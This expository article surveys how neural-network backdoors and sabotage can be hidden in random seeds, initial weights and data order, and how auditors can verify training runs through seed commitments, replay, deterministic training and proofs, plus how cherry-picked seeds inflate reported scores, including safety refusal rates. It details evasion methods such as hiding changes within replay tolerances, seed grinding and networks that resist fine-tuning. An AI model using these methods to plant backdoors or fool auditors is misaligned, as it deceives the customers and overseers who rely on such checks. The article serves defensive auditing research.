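Other researchers are trying to do the same for more realistic networks. Bogdanov and colleagues mention two 2026 papers on image classifiers, one about pre-trained models and the other about backdoors that survive several defences applied after training. The evidence that these backdoors are undetectable is experimental or rests on computational assumptions, so neither paper proves that no test could detect them.

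### A backdoor as proof of who trained a model

An honest trainer could use the same secret to prove that they trained a model. They would reveal the pattern, and anyone could check it by running the model on two inputs, all zeros and the pattern itself. If the outputs are almost the same, whoever revealed the pattern knew something that an outsider couldn't have worked out from the weights.

Revealing the pattern also gives everyone the backdoor. Bogdanov and his co-authors suggest using zero-knowledge proofs, which would let the trainer prove repeatedly that it knows the pattern without disclosing it. The proof identifies whoever generated the first layer, who may be the author of a software library rather than the company that trained the model. An auditor who learns that a model has a planted pattern should also ask what it was for, since the trainer may have meant it as a signature.

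### Harmful starting weights, data order and noise

Experiments on ordinary networks have shown cruder attacks. In *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning*, Grosse, Trost and colleagues (2019) drew initial weights honestly, then changed only their order within each layer. The average, the spread and every other statistic that ignores order stayed the same, but many units now output 0 whatever the input, which left the network with little capacity to learn.

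The researchers trained 50 networks for each setting and compared them with 50 undisturbed networks that used the same seeds:

| Image set | Usual accuracy | Accuracy after reordering |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | over 98% | 50% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | over 90% | just over 50% |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 65% | 43–50% |

The attacker doesn't need to know the training data. This is sabotage rather than a backdoor, because the attacker gains no secret control and the owner can see that the network performs badly, though the owner might blame something else. The researchers looked at 115 questions about failing networks on programming help sites and found only four where the advice could have exposed the attack. In three of those, the network was failing in a way that this attack doesn't cause.

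An attacker can also manipulate the order of the training examples without changing the initial weights. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues changed neither the data nor the network, but found that one pass through the data in an order chosen by the attacker could slow training or undo what the network had learned. They could also introduce backdoors by ordering ordinary examples so that they had the effect of poisoned ones. Later work on this kind of backdoor includes *TOGA* (2026), by Qixuan Jin and colleagues.

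Random numbers matter after training as well. In randomised smoothing, a program adds random noise to an input many times and combines the network's answers. This makes the result less sensitive to small changes and lets the program certify how large a change is harmless. Goldwasser and her co-authors propose a similar method for neutralising backdoors without finding them. However, the user has to know roughly how large a change the backdoor needs. A trainer who knows how much noise the user will add can also design the backdoor to withstand it.

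In *Machine Learning Needs Better Randomness Standards*, Pranav Dahiya, Shumailov and Ross Anderson attacked the noise used in randomized smoothing. They altered the random number generator so that smoothing overstated or understated the robustness of some inputs by a factor of up to 81. NIST's recommended randomness tests did not detect a version of the attack hidden in the generator. An auditor who relies on smoothing therefore also has to check where its noise comes from.

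### Is poisoned data an easier route?

A trainer who controls the data has a simpler option, which is to add examples that contain a particular mark and label them all with the answer the trainer wants. The network then learns to associate the mark with that answer. This works on ordinary networks and doesn't require a frozen first layer. An attacker who can replace the initial weights through a software library could probably do many other harmful things too. For most models, an auditor should therefore examine the data and the software before checking for manipulated seeds or initial weights.

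The objection is weaker when the customer supplies the data and checks the training. Goldwasser and her co-authors consider a customer who demands a mathematical proof that the trainer ran exactly the agreed program on the agreed data. This check would catch poisoned data, but it would miss doctored randomness unless the proof covered that too. Poisoning also tends to leave traces, and the researchers think existing statistical defences would probably detect it.

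A customer also can't count on a little extra training to remove a backdoor. The same researchers show how to turn any network into one that computes the same function but doesn't change under gradient descent, the usual training method. The new network contains three copies of the old one and takes a majority vote. A small change to any single weight affects at most one copy, so the vote stays the same and gradient descent leaves the weights as they are. Adding the copies and the vote changes the network's structure, so a customer who specified the structure would notice.

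### Choosing a seed instead of the weights

The undetectability theorems all assume that the trainer can set the random weights directly. If the auditor requires the program to compute them from a short seed, and the trainer can't change the generator, the trainer can only use seed grinding. Neither the 2022 nor the 2026 theorem covers this case, so the following estimates are inferred from the size of the search, not taken from a published result.

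A 64-bit seed has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible values. The trainer needs one whose weights happen to have the wanted property:

| What the trainer wants | Chance per seed |
|---|---|
| A cosine network with 100 features, all within 0.05 of the half that a given key needs | about 1 in 10^100 |
| The most harmful arrangement of a layer with 100 weights, half of them small | 1 in 10^29 |
| One particular order for 60,000 training images | 1 in 2^865,800 |
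| Approval of one borderline loan application, if a fiftieth of honest runs approve it | 1 in 50 |

In the first row, g·key lands within 0.05 of a half about one time in ten, and this has to happen 100 times. The trainer could try many keys for each seed, but even 10^20 keys for every possible seed would give only about 10^39 attempts. The second row uses a formula from Grosse and colleagues for the chance of getting such an arrangement by accident. Milder versions of these effects are more common, and many different orders of the images might do similar damage, so the figures overstate the difficulty for a trainer who would accept one of these alternatives.

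For the 2026 backdoor, choosing among seeds gives the trainer almost no lasting advantage over outsiders. The trainer can test many patterns against many sets of weights, but once the network is public, anyone can find an equally good pattern by testing just as many against the one set the trainer used. With 100 outputs, 2^80 attempts would typically find a pattern that only reduces every output to about 0.8 of its usual size, which is of little use.

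These estimates depend on how the program turns the seed into weights. The Mersenne Twister, a widely used generator, has an internal state of 19,937 bits. A trainer who can load any state, instead of a short seed, can choose its first 624 32-bit outputs. The auditor should therefore fix the seed length, the generator and the method of converting its output into weights before the trainer picks a seed. The same generator should also supply the numbers for shuffling and dropout, since honestly chosen initial weights don't prevent an attack through the data order.

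The last row of the table is still a problem, because the trainer needs only about 50 training runs to find such a seed. The same method lets a researcher pick the seed with the best score. An auditor can prevent both by taking the seed from a public beacon after the trainer has committed to the code, the data and all other settings.

Goldwasser and her co-authors suggest three remedies. The customer can supply the random numbers, the trainer can draw them and prove it did so properly, or several servers can generate them jointly. In each case, somebody still has to verify that the training run used those numbers. The researchers warn that proving a whole training run correct takes far more computation than the training itself. The remedies work best when the customer has specified the training method, because a company hired for its expertise chooses much more than the random numbers.

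Many developers start from a model that somebody else has trained instead of from random weights. An auditor can't regenerate that model's weights from a short seed without repeating the earlier training. Checking the new run's seed verifies only the shuffling, the dropout and the initial weights of any added layers, so the auditor also has to ask for records of the earlier run.

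## Checking the randomness of a training run

A dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in a network's random numbers so well that nobody can find it in the finished weights. An auditor therefore has to fix the source of those numbers before training starts and check afterwards that the run used them.

### Deriving the master seed

The trainer and the auditor can agree on these steps:

1. The trainer gathers the training code, the data and the configuration, and publishes one hash of all three as a commitment.
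2. The trainer announces which future value of a public randomness beacon the run will use.
3. Once the beacon publishes that value, the program hashes it together with the commitment. The result is the master seed, which anyone with the two inputs can recompute.
4. The program hashes the master seed with a label, such as "initial weights" or "data order", to get a separate seed for each kind of random draw.
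5. During training, the trainer regularly saves checkpoints and publishes their hashes. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights and of everything else the program needs to continue from that point.

A trainer who later changes the code or the data gets a different master seed, so the published checkpoints no longer fit.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a similar scheme without a beacon. The program hashes every training example, adds a 32-bit number that the trainer picks, and hashes the result to get the seed. The scheme is meant to make it hard for a trainer to find a second dataset that would explain the same weights, and it does so because changing one bit of the data changes the seed and reshuffles everything. It does much less against seed grinding. The trainer can try all 4.3 billion values of the number, then list the same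 examples in another order and start again. Even 1,000 examples have about 2^8,529 possible orders. A beacon value that arrives after the commitment stops the trainer from using either the number or the order to choose the seed.

The configuration also has to specify what happens when a long run crashes or a batch of data disrupts learning. Trainers sometimes skip such batches, and somebody who handles these problems by hand can choose between several continuations of the run. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe how the company Gensyn trained a language model with 1.61 billion weights under a fixed rule. The program skipped five steps whenever the gradient, the calculated direction and size of the next adjustment, exceeded a set limit. This happened twice in 80,957 steps.

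### Listing every random draw

Each kind of draw needs its own entry in the configuration:

| Random draw | What the auditor needs besides the seed |
|---|---|
| Initial weights | The order of the layers and the formula that turns draws into weights |
| Data order | The full list of examples and the rule for sharing them among processors |
| Dropout | The training step, the layer and the position of each unit |
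| Augmentation, such as random cropping of images | The number of the example and of the current pass through the data |
| Sampling in reinforcement learning | The prompt, the position in the answer and the model's exact probabilities there |

Reinforcement learning is the hardest case. The model writes answers, a program scores them, and the model learns from the scores, so the random draws partly determine the training data. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "no" 0.3 and "maybe" 0.2. A draw of 0.62 selects "no", because it falls between 0.5 and 0.8. If the draw is 0.5000001, a tiny rounding difference in the auditor's copy of the probabilities can turn "no" into "yes", and the rest of the answer will differ too. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) points out that these systems generate answers with one program and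 score them with another, and that the two can compute different probabilities.

Ordinary pseudorandom generators make this bookkeeping difficult, because each number depends on how many the program has already drawn. A counter-based generator calculates draw number i from only the seed and i, so an auditor can regenerate the dropout of step 50,000 without going through the earlier steps. Gensyn used a generator of this kind, partly because the standard generators on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA graphics processor (GPU) and an Apple GPU produce three different sequences from the same seed.

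To look for random draws that the master seed doesn't control, an auditor can run the first few training steps twice on the same machine with the same master seed and the software in deterministic mode. If the runs differ, such a draw may be the cause. The auditor should then change the master seed and confirm that the initial weights, the data order and the dropout all change. This catches a draw with its own fixed seed, which would stay the same.

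Harmless-looking details, such as the name of a data source, can act as part of a seed. Gensyn's program shuffles each source's files with a seed that combines the master seed, a hash of the source's name and the pass number. Renaming the main web collection would therefore rearrange 240 million documents. The master seed was 42, which is so popular with programmers that choosing it left little room for manipulation. But everyone knew it in advance, so a dishonest trainer could have tried different source names until the order suited them. Nothing suggests that Gensyn did this, and using a beacon would have ruled it out with almost no extra effort.

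### Regenerating the initial weights

To check the initial weights, the auditor runs the initialisation code with the right seed and compares the hash of the result with the hash of the first checkpoint. This takes one short calculation per weight, or 1.6 billion for Gensyn's model, which is trivial compared with a month of training on 48 GPUs.

The weights must exactly match those generated from the random bits, because a small mismatch that the trainer blames on rounding could also come from someone adjusting the weights. The configuration therefore has to specify the formula for turning random bits into weights, since different machines may round logarithms and cosines differently. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, found that even PyTorch's standard function for drawing normally distributed numbers could give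 different results for long inputs with the same seed, so they wrote their own dropout code.

Some networks may not need random initial weights. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) computes them by a fixed formula and reports the same hash on four types of NVIDIA GPU. The trainer then has no seed to choose for the weights, though shuffling the data still requires one. The paper uses MD5, and people can deliberately make two files with the same MD5 hash, so an auditor should ask for SHA-256.

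Passing this check proves that the published starting weights came from the seed, but not that the customer's model was trained from those weights. The model could come from a different run. To rule that out, the auditor needs to repeat the training or obtain a proof of it.

### Replaying segments

The simplest replay is a complete second run, which is often feasible for a small model. For a large one, the auditor repeats only some of the segments between checkpoints. For each segment, the auditor loads the starting checkpoint, carries out the recorded steps with the committed data and seeds, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

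The trainer must publish the hashes of all the checkpoints before learning which segments the auditor will check. Otherwise the trainer could prepare only those segments honestly. The auditor can pick the segments with dice or with a randomness beacon value published after the hashes.

If a share f of the segments is false, n random checks miss them all with probability (1 − f)^n. With 1 per cent false and 300 checks, this is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. The table gives the results for a run of 10,000 segments when the auditor never checks the same one twice:

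| False segments | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 29 |
| 100 | 95% | 294 |
| 10 | 26% | about 2,590 |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |

Random checks work well against a trainer who skipped much of the training to save money, but not against sabotage, which may require only one false segment. A trainer could publish honest checkpoints up to some point and then continue with checkpoints from a secret second run, so that only the segment at the join is false. Three hundred random checks would miss that segment 97 per cent of the time.

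The auditor should therefore replay some specific segments in addition to the random ones. These include the first segment, which connects the regenerated weights to the rest of the run, and the last, which produces the model that the customer receives. The auditor should also replay segments next to a restart and segments in which the weights moved unusually far, since a join between two runs usually shows up as a sudden jump in the weights.

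### Why two honest runs differ

Replay is complicated because a computer can give different answers to the same sum. Computers store most weights as floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, and they round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

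A GPU divides a long sum among thousands of small processors. In some programs, the processors add their parts to the total as they finish, so the order of addition can change between runs on the same machine. Deterministic software settings can prevent this, but a different type of GPU may still divide the sum differently. When the batch size changes, the software may also switch to a different kernel (the small program that carries out an operation on the GPU). Some kernels round after multiplying and again after adding, while others round only once. Yang and colleagues note that even a driver update can change the last bits.

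These differences grow because each training step starts from the result of the one before. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same networks on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software, seed and deterministic settings. Each type gave repeatable results, but the weights from different types drifted further and further apart. The final models can have similar overall accuracy and still make different predictions on individual cases.

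### Proof-of-learning and its tolerance

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021), by Hengrui Jia and colleagues, dealt with this by allowing a tolerance. The trainer records checkpoints and the batches used between them. A verifier then replays a segment and accepts it if the resulting weights are close enough to the recorded ones.

One common measure divides the distance between the two results by the average distance they moved from the starting checkpoint. Suppose a network has two weights, which start at (0, 0). The trainer reports (3, 4), and the replay gives (3.3, 4.4). The results are 0.5 apart, and they are 5 and 5.5 from the start, so the relative error is 0.5/5.25, or 9.5 per cent. The verifier has to decide whether hardware could have caused an error of that size. According to *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), nobody has a precise enough model of the hardware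 noise to set the error limit properly.

A trainer can hide changes inside any tolerance. If a million weights move a total distance of 10 during a segment and the auditor accepts an error of 1 per cent, the trainer can move the result by about 0.1 in any direction, for example by changing 100 chosen weights by 0.01 each. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that changes this small could insert a backdoor and that their method would miss them. The trainer can do this in every segment, so over 1,000 segments the changes could add up to a distance of 100 if they all pointed the same way and training did not undo them.

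Proof-of-learning was also designed for a different opponent, a thief who falsely claims to own a model and would use less computation to forge a training record than the owner used to train it. Someone checking for manipulated random numbers has to consider the original trainer, who has the computing power to do the whole run twice.

Researchers soon found forgeries that took little computation. A forger could choose "random" initial weights that were already close to the finished ones, or create examples that pushed the weights in the desired direction. To save work, early verifiers replayed only the segments with the largest changes, and the 2022 paper showed that a forger could control which segments they replayed. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) describes how a successful forgery could result in two valid records of the same model that list different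 training examples, so the model would appear both to have used a particular example and not to have used it.

### Testing what the model has just learned

Choi and colleagues defend against these forgeries by deriving the initial weights and data order from a seed that depends on the data. A forger then can't choose convenient initial weights. The forger also can't tailor an example to the weights the model will have when it reaches that example, because changing the example changes the seed. They argue that this makes forgery impractical, but they call their protocol a set of heuristics and don't give a complete proof.

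They also found a cheap way to check every segment. A model does slightly better on examples it has just seen than on similar ones it hasn't. Their memorisation score for an example is

average loss on unseen examples − loss on this example,

where loss measures how badly the model predicts the text. If unseen texts have an average loss of 3.2 and a particular text has a loss of 3.0, its score is 0.2. Scores are normally highest at the checkpoint immediately after the model trained on those texts, then fall as it forgets them. An invented checkpoint doesn't show this pattern.

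The researchers tested this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, and on published checkpoints of models with up to 1 billion weights. Testing 1 per cent of the examples takes about 1.3 per cent as much computation as the training run. The scores revealed a switch between two runs, even when a forger tried to disguise it by blending the weights gradually. They also helped identify segments where the trainer had left out as little as 5 per cent of the claimed data.

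Secretly added data is harder to catch, because the auditor doesn't have the extra examples to test. In experiments, replaying the affected segment revealed the additions, but the auditor has to pick the right segment. The protocol can miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. It also does not cover reinforcement learning, where nobody has the complete data in advance. The protocol is better suited to checking a trainer's general account of the data than to ruling out a backdoor.

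### Finding the disputed step

Srivastava and colleagues removed the tolerance by making different GPUs produce identical results. Their program calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds to 32 bits after each layer, which removes most of the hardware differences. A few values are so close to a rounding boundary that the GPUs still round them differently. For example, if one GPU gets 2.4999 and another gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded such values, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

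This method produced identical weights on all three GPU types for a 23-million-weight image classifier and a 117-million-weight GPT-2. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The rounding records for GPT-2 took about 20 megabytes per step, or 200 gigabytes for 10,000 steps.

When the results should be identical, two people who disagree can search for the first false segment. They hash their checkpoints and combine the hashes in pairs until one is left, forming a Merkle tree. If their final hashes differ, they follow the mismatch down the tree. With 1,024 checkpoints, they can find the disputed segment in ten comparisons, and a judge only has to rerun that segment. The method is called optimistic because people accept the result unless somebody challenges it.

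The rounding records give a dishonest trainer some freedom. The auditor had to copy about 25 rounding decisions per step for the image classifier, so a trainer who knew which GPU the auditor would use could choose among as many as 2^25, or 34 million, results of a single step. The researchers doubt that anyone could plant a chosen backdoor this way, since every available result comes from the agreed data and settings. But the trainer might need only a few bits of freedom to change the decision on one borderline loan application. The auditor can require coarser rounding, which left no decisions to copy in both of the researchers' tests but made training slower.

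*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) narrows a dispute down further. A client gives the same job to two or more providers. If their answers differ, a referee finds the first step where they disagree, then the first disputed operation within that step, and repeats only that operation. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. Providers who save 20 checkpoints at each stage of the search have to repeat less than 6 per cent of the training.

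The client gets the right answer as long as one provider is honest, but has to pay for at least two runs. The client must also supply the initial weights or derive them from a trusted seed. If one provider supplied doctored weights for both runs, the honest provider would reproduce their effects exactly and there would be no dispute.

### Training that repeats bit for bit

Verde doesn't need rounding records because its software library, RepOps, carries out floating-point operations in the same order on every supported GPU. Fixing the order made training a Llama model with about 1 billion weights roughly 60 per cent slower on an NVIDIA A100.

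Gensyn then extended RepOps to ordinary processors and Apple GPUs and used it to train OPEN-1B on 400 billion tokens (pieces of text). Gensyn released the data, the code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. An auditor can replay any step on one machine and expect the result to match the original bit for bit.

This made training much slower. Standard PyTorch processed 5.2 times as many tokens per second on the full cluster of 48 GPUs, and 6.8 times as many on a single machine with eight GPUs. Hashing added about six seconds to each step. At the measured speeds, ordinary training would have taken four days instead of four weeks. Gensyn says the slowdown is why it trained the model on only a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable model that scored better on most tests. Gensyn made these measurements itself, and its comparison with PyTorch is more demanding than Verde's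 because it used a heavily optimised baseline.

Until others have replayed the training steps, the final hash only records the company's claim that it trained the model as declared, although Donaghy and colleagues say the hash "definitively proves" this. A typical step took 28 seconds on 48 GPUs, which is about 22 minutes on one, so replaying the 100 steps between two checkpoints would take a single GPU of the same type about a day and a half. Gensyn hopes that many volunteers will share the work. If they chose steps at random, they would need an average of about 960,000 replays to cover all 80,957, so assigning the steps would be better. A replay would also be more convincing with independently written software than with RepOps, which is Gensyn's proprietary library.

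Training slows down much less if it only needs to be repeatable on the same type of GPU. The remaining slowdown often comes from attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones. According to *DASH* (2026), making the gradient calculation deterministic in FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention program, can reduce its speed by up to 37.9 per cent. DASH recovers some of the lost speed by scheduling the additions more efficiently.

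*FoldAttention* (Achanta, 2026) avoids the problem by rounding every contribution to a whole number of small units before adding. In the earlier example, counting in tenths gives 1,000 + 4 + 4 = 1,008 in any order. On one type of NVIDIA GPU, this deterministic gradient calculation ran 5% faster than the best ordinary version. The paper is a single researcher's preprint and covers only one part of training.

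Large developers want repeatable training for their own reasons, such as finding bugs. Yang and colleagues report that DeepSeek made the whole training system for its V4 model deterministic, and that its matrix multiplication mostly matched the speed of a standard method. Repeatability on this scale would make exact audits possible, but an outsider would still need the data, the code and suitable hardware.

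### Proofs without a replay

A trainer who can't share the data or the weights could provide a zero-knowledge proof that the training followed the agreed program. The auditor can check the proof quickly, but Arun and colleagues estimate that producing it takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the training.

Kaizen, a 2024 system, proved single training steps of an image network with 10 million weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that this took about 15 minutes per step, while Srivastava and colleagues report 22. Even at 15 minutes per step, proving a run with as many steps as OPEN-1B would take more than two years, although Kaizen's network is far smaller.

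Later systems are faster because they prove less. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers only fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, and only a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains small matrices added to them. Liang and colleagues prove how well a finished model scores on texts that the auditor picks after the trainer has committed to the weights:

| System | What it proves | Proving time |
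|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One training step, 10 million weights | 15–22 minutes |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One step of fine-tuning small added matrices | 17–31 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | A score, 1.1–1.5 billion weights | 41–59 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | A score, 13 billion weights | 131 seconds |

At 17 seconds per step, proving 10,000 steps of fine-tuning would take about two days, which is practical for a valuable model. But the proof doesn't cover the training of the original model. Liang and colleagues timed the model's main operations separately. Despite its name, which stands for "proof of training", their system reveals nothing about the seed or the training steps. A model with a well-hidden backdoor would get the same good score as one without a backdoor.

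The auditor should check that a proof of training starts from the master seed and covers how the initial weights, the data order and every other random draw were computed. If the proof takes the initial weights as given, the auditor has to regenerate them separately.

Special hardware offers an alternative that requires less computation. Some GPUs, including NVIDIA's H100, can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement about what they ran. Srivastava and colleagues warn that clients lose all protection if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU.

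Checks on deployed models also need seeds that the operator can't influence. One example is the check in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025), which relies on repeating the sampling from a fixed seed.

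## Detecting results picked from many seeds

Replaying a training run shows that the published model came from the recorded seed, but not how many other runs the trainer threw away. Someone can train a model with 100 seeds, publish the best run and keep an honest record of it. The model has no backdoor, and anyone who repeats the run gets the same score. But readers will wrongly assume that the training method normally produces models this good.

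### When choosing a seed is acceptable

Developers can have good reasons for trying several seeds. In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) argues that they should tune the seed like any other setting. A company that sells one model can fairly train ten and sell the best, as long as it tests the chosen model on new data and doesn't attribute the whole result to its method. Bethard also examined 85 papers on language processing and found risky uses of seeds in more than half, such as relying on one fixed seed for replicability.

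Researchers can also report how much their results vary by chance. *SD-Search* (2026) trained a language model to use a search engine, with five seeds for its own method and five for a rival. The average share of correct answers was 0.428 for the new method and 0.404 for the rival, each with a standard deviation of 0.008. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) discloses that some of its tables rely on single runs, gives the spread across three seeds and advises readers to treat small differences as ties. These disclosures help readers judge how much luck might have contributed, which they can't do when a researcher reports only the best run and hides the rest.

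### What the best run gains

Suppose that scores from different seeds follow a normal distribution, and let Φ(x) be the share of runs that score below x standard deviations above the mean. All n runs stay below that level with probability Φ(x)^n. For 100 runs and x = 2.5, this is 0.9938^100, or 54 per cent, so the best run has a 46 per cent chance of scoring higher still. On average, the best run gains:

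| Runs | Gain over the mean, in standard deviations | Gain if the standard deviation is 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 points |

If a method averages 80 per cent accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, someone who runs it with 100 seeds and publishes only the best result can expect to report about 81.25 per cent. A rival who runs the same method once will typically get about 80 per cent, so readers will see a false gain of about 1.25 points. Trying another 900 seeds would raise the expected best result by only about 0.37 points.

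Real scores often fit this formula. Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, trained an image classifier with 500 seeds. The mean accuracy was 77.56 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.68. The best run reached 79.64 per cent, which is 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, close to the 3.0 the formula predicts. The formula failed when they fine-tuned a pre-trained model instead. The best of those 500 runs was only 0.01 points above the mean, because most scores were bunched at the top, with a tail of worse runs below.

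In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) measured the effect on 1,965 datasets using random forests, which combine many randomised decision trees. The score was AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Picking the best of 5, 10 or 100 seeds raised AUC by an average of 0.012, 0.016 or 0.026. The formula for normally distributed scores gives the same three numbers if the typical standard deviation is 0.0105. Logistic regression gained nothing, because it produces the same model whatever the seed.

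A lucky run may lose part of its lead on new data, because some of its luck was specific to the test questions. If those questions account for half of the variance between seeds, the chosen model in the example will keep only half of its 1.25-point lead on new questions. In a related experiment, Roth found that the gain from picking the best of ten seeds fell from 0.137 on datasets of 50 rows to 0.005 on datasets of 10,000.

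Reporting an average doesn't help if the researcher chooses which runs to average. Bao and Bindschaedler simulated this "seed hacking" by drawing ten of their fine-tuning runs, treating the best three as a "new" method and comparing them with three random runs of the same method. Under a common rule, a new method counts as better if its mean minus one standard deviation is above the old method's mean plus one standard deviation. The "new" method wrongly passed this test in 345 of 1,000 trials. It passed a paired t-test in 141, compared with about 50 when seeds are chosen honestly.

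Differentially private training adds noise to protect the people in the training data. The seed determines this noise, so choosing the seed also breaks the privacy guarantee if an adversary can work out how the trainer chose it.

### How much scores vary between seeds

In the best-known early measurement of seed effects, *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained a small image classifier with 10,000 seeds, at 30 seconds a run. Accuracy averaged 90.02 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.23, and ranged from 89.01 to 90.83. With 50 seeds on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, the range was only about half a percentage point, partly because all the runs started from the same pre-trained weights. Picard notes that differences this small can still get a paper published.

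Language models' average scores are fairly stable across seeds. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy was generally consistent, apart from two unusual runs at the largest size, but models differing only in seed agreed just moderately on individual answers.

A researcher who picks the best of many seeds can gain more by also choosing which test to report. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), a new training stage raised the average over many tasks by 1.7 to 1.9 points with each of three seeds. On a grammar test, its effect ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9.

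Fixing only the initial weights or only the data order removes little of this variation. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained models with 300 million parameters, five for each combination of fixed and varied seeds. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both seeds varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) also found large differences in benchmark accuracy between models with 1.3 billion parameters trained with a fixed data order.

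When a model is trained further, the choice of seed can change whether the training appears to help. *Phantom Gains* (2026) tested a method that trains a model on answers chosen by majority vote among its own attempts. Accuracy rose by 4.0 points with one seed and fell by 2.8 and 1.0 points with the other two. Publishing only the result from the seed that raised accuracy would make the method look successful.

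Reinforcement learning has a longer record of such problems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a 2021 analysis of Atari games in which comparisons based on five runs per game showed false improvements more than half the time. In *What Broke & Why*, a handbook based on the author's own experiments, Verma (2026) assumes a standard deviation of 5 points between seeds when training language models with reinforcement learning. Under that assumption, a researcher needs about 16 seeds per method to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gain of 5 points, 44 for a gain of 3 and 99 for a gain of 2.

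Fairness scores can vary between seeds even when the usual accuracy score hardly changes. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recognition model with six seeds. The error rates were within 0.04 points of each other on a standard test similar to the training data, but differed by up to 8.57 points on a more varied collection of voices.

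They also measured the gap between ethnic groups, defined as the highest group error rate minus the lowest, divided by the overall rate. In a balanced comparison, the seed explained 85.3 per cent of the variation in this gap, while the amount of audio compression, a deliberate design choice, explained 8.3 per cent. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.108, so choosing the fairest of 100 runs would shrink the gap by about 0.27. The researchers advise ignoring differences below 0.30 between two single runs. With about twice as much training data, the seed mattered less on most measures. These figures are rough because they come from only six seeds.

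A language model's safety score can change without retraining, because the model usually picks its words partly at random. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) sent harmful requests to several models with five sampling seeds. At a common setting for randomness, 12 to 24 per cent of the requests were refused with some seeds but not with others.

The overall refusal rate varies much less, since changes in opposite directions mostly cancel. For example, if a model refuses each of 150 requests in a 1,000-request test half the time and responds consistently to the rest, the refusal rate has a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Picking the best of 100 test runs would improve the rate by about 1.5 points, which could matter if the model has to pass a fixed threshold.

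### Rerunning with the reviewer's seeds

A reviewer can combine four checks:

1. Before training starts, agree on the code, the number of runs, their seeds and how to summarise the scores. A public beacon can supply the seeds.
2. Ask for a count of all runs, including abandoned ones, and the reason for stopping when the researcher did.
3. Repeat the published run with its own seed, then train again with seeds that the reviewer draws.
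4. Compare the published score with the scores from the new seeds.

Rerunning the published seed is useful because different hardware or software can also change a score. If the rerun doesn't reproduce the original score, the reviewer has to resolve the discrepancy before suspecting the choice of seed.

For the comparison, let m be the number of reruns and s their standard deviation. The reviewer calculates

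t = (published score − mean of the reruns) / (s × √(1 + 1/m)).

Suppose the published score is 81.25 and five reruns give 79.4, 79.8, 80.0, 80.2 and 80.6. Their mean is 80.0 and their standard deviation s is 0.45, so t is about 2.55. For an ordinary run, t would exceed 2.13 only 5 per cent of the time, so the published score is suspiciously high.

Five reruns won't always be enough. The following table gives the chance of exposing a score 2.5 standard deviations above the true mean, the typical gain from 100 hidden runs:

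| Reruns | Suspicious if t exceeds | Chance of exposing the gain | Chance if the spread is already known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.92 | 42% | 85% |
| 5 | 2.13 | 64% | 94% |
| 10 | 1.83 | 87% | 99% |
| 20 | 1.73 | 98% | almost 100% |

The last column assumes that the standard deviation is known from earlier experiments, so the reviewer can use it instead of s, with a threshold of 1.64. If it isn't known, ten reruns are a sensible target. If the scores may not follow a normal distribution, the reviewer can do 19 reruns and check whether the published score beats them all, which an ordinary run would do only once in 20 times.

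The best of ten runs is much harder to detect, because it is typically 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and one ordinary run in 16 scores at least that high. However, a reviewer can correct the score without proving that anyone hid runs. The average of ten reruns is a better estimate of what the method achieves, and its standard error is only 0.16 points if the standard deviation is 0.5.

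A suspicious score can also come from an honest researcher. Picard points out that people who keep adjusting a model get a new random outcome each time, even if the adjustments do nothing. Conferences then favour the highest scores among thousands of submissions. He calls this "implicit seed selection". A count of runs should therefore include those with slightly different settings. Otherwise, a researcher who tried 100 versions could truthfully report using a single seed.

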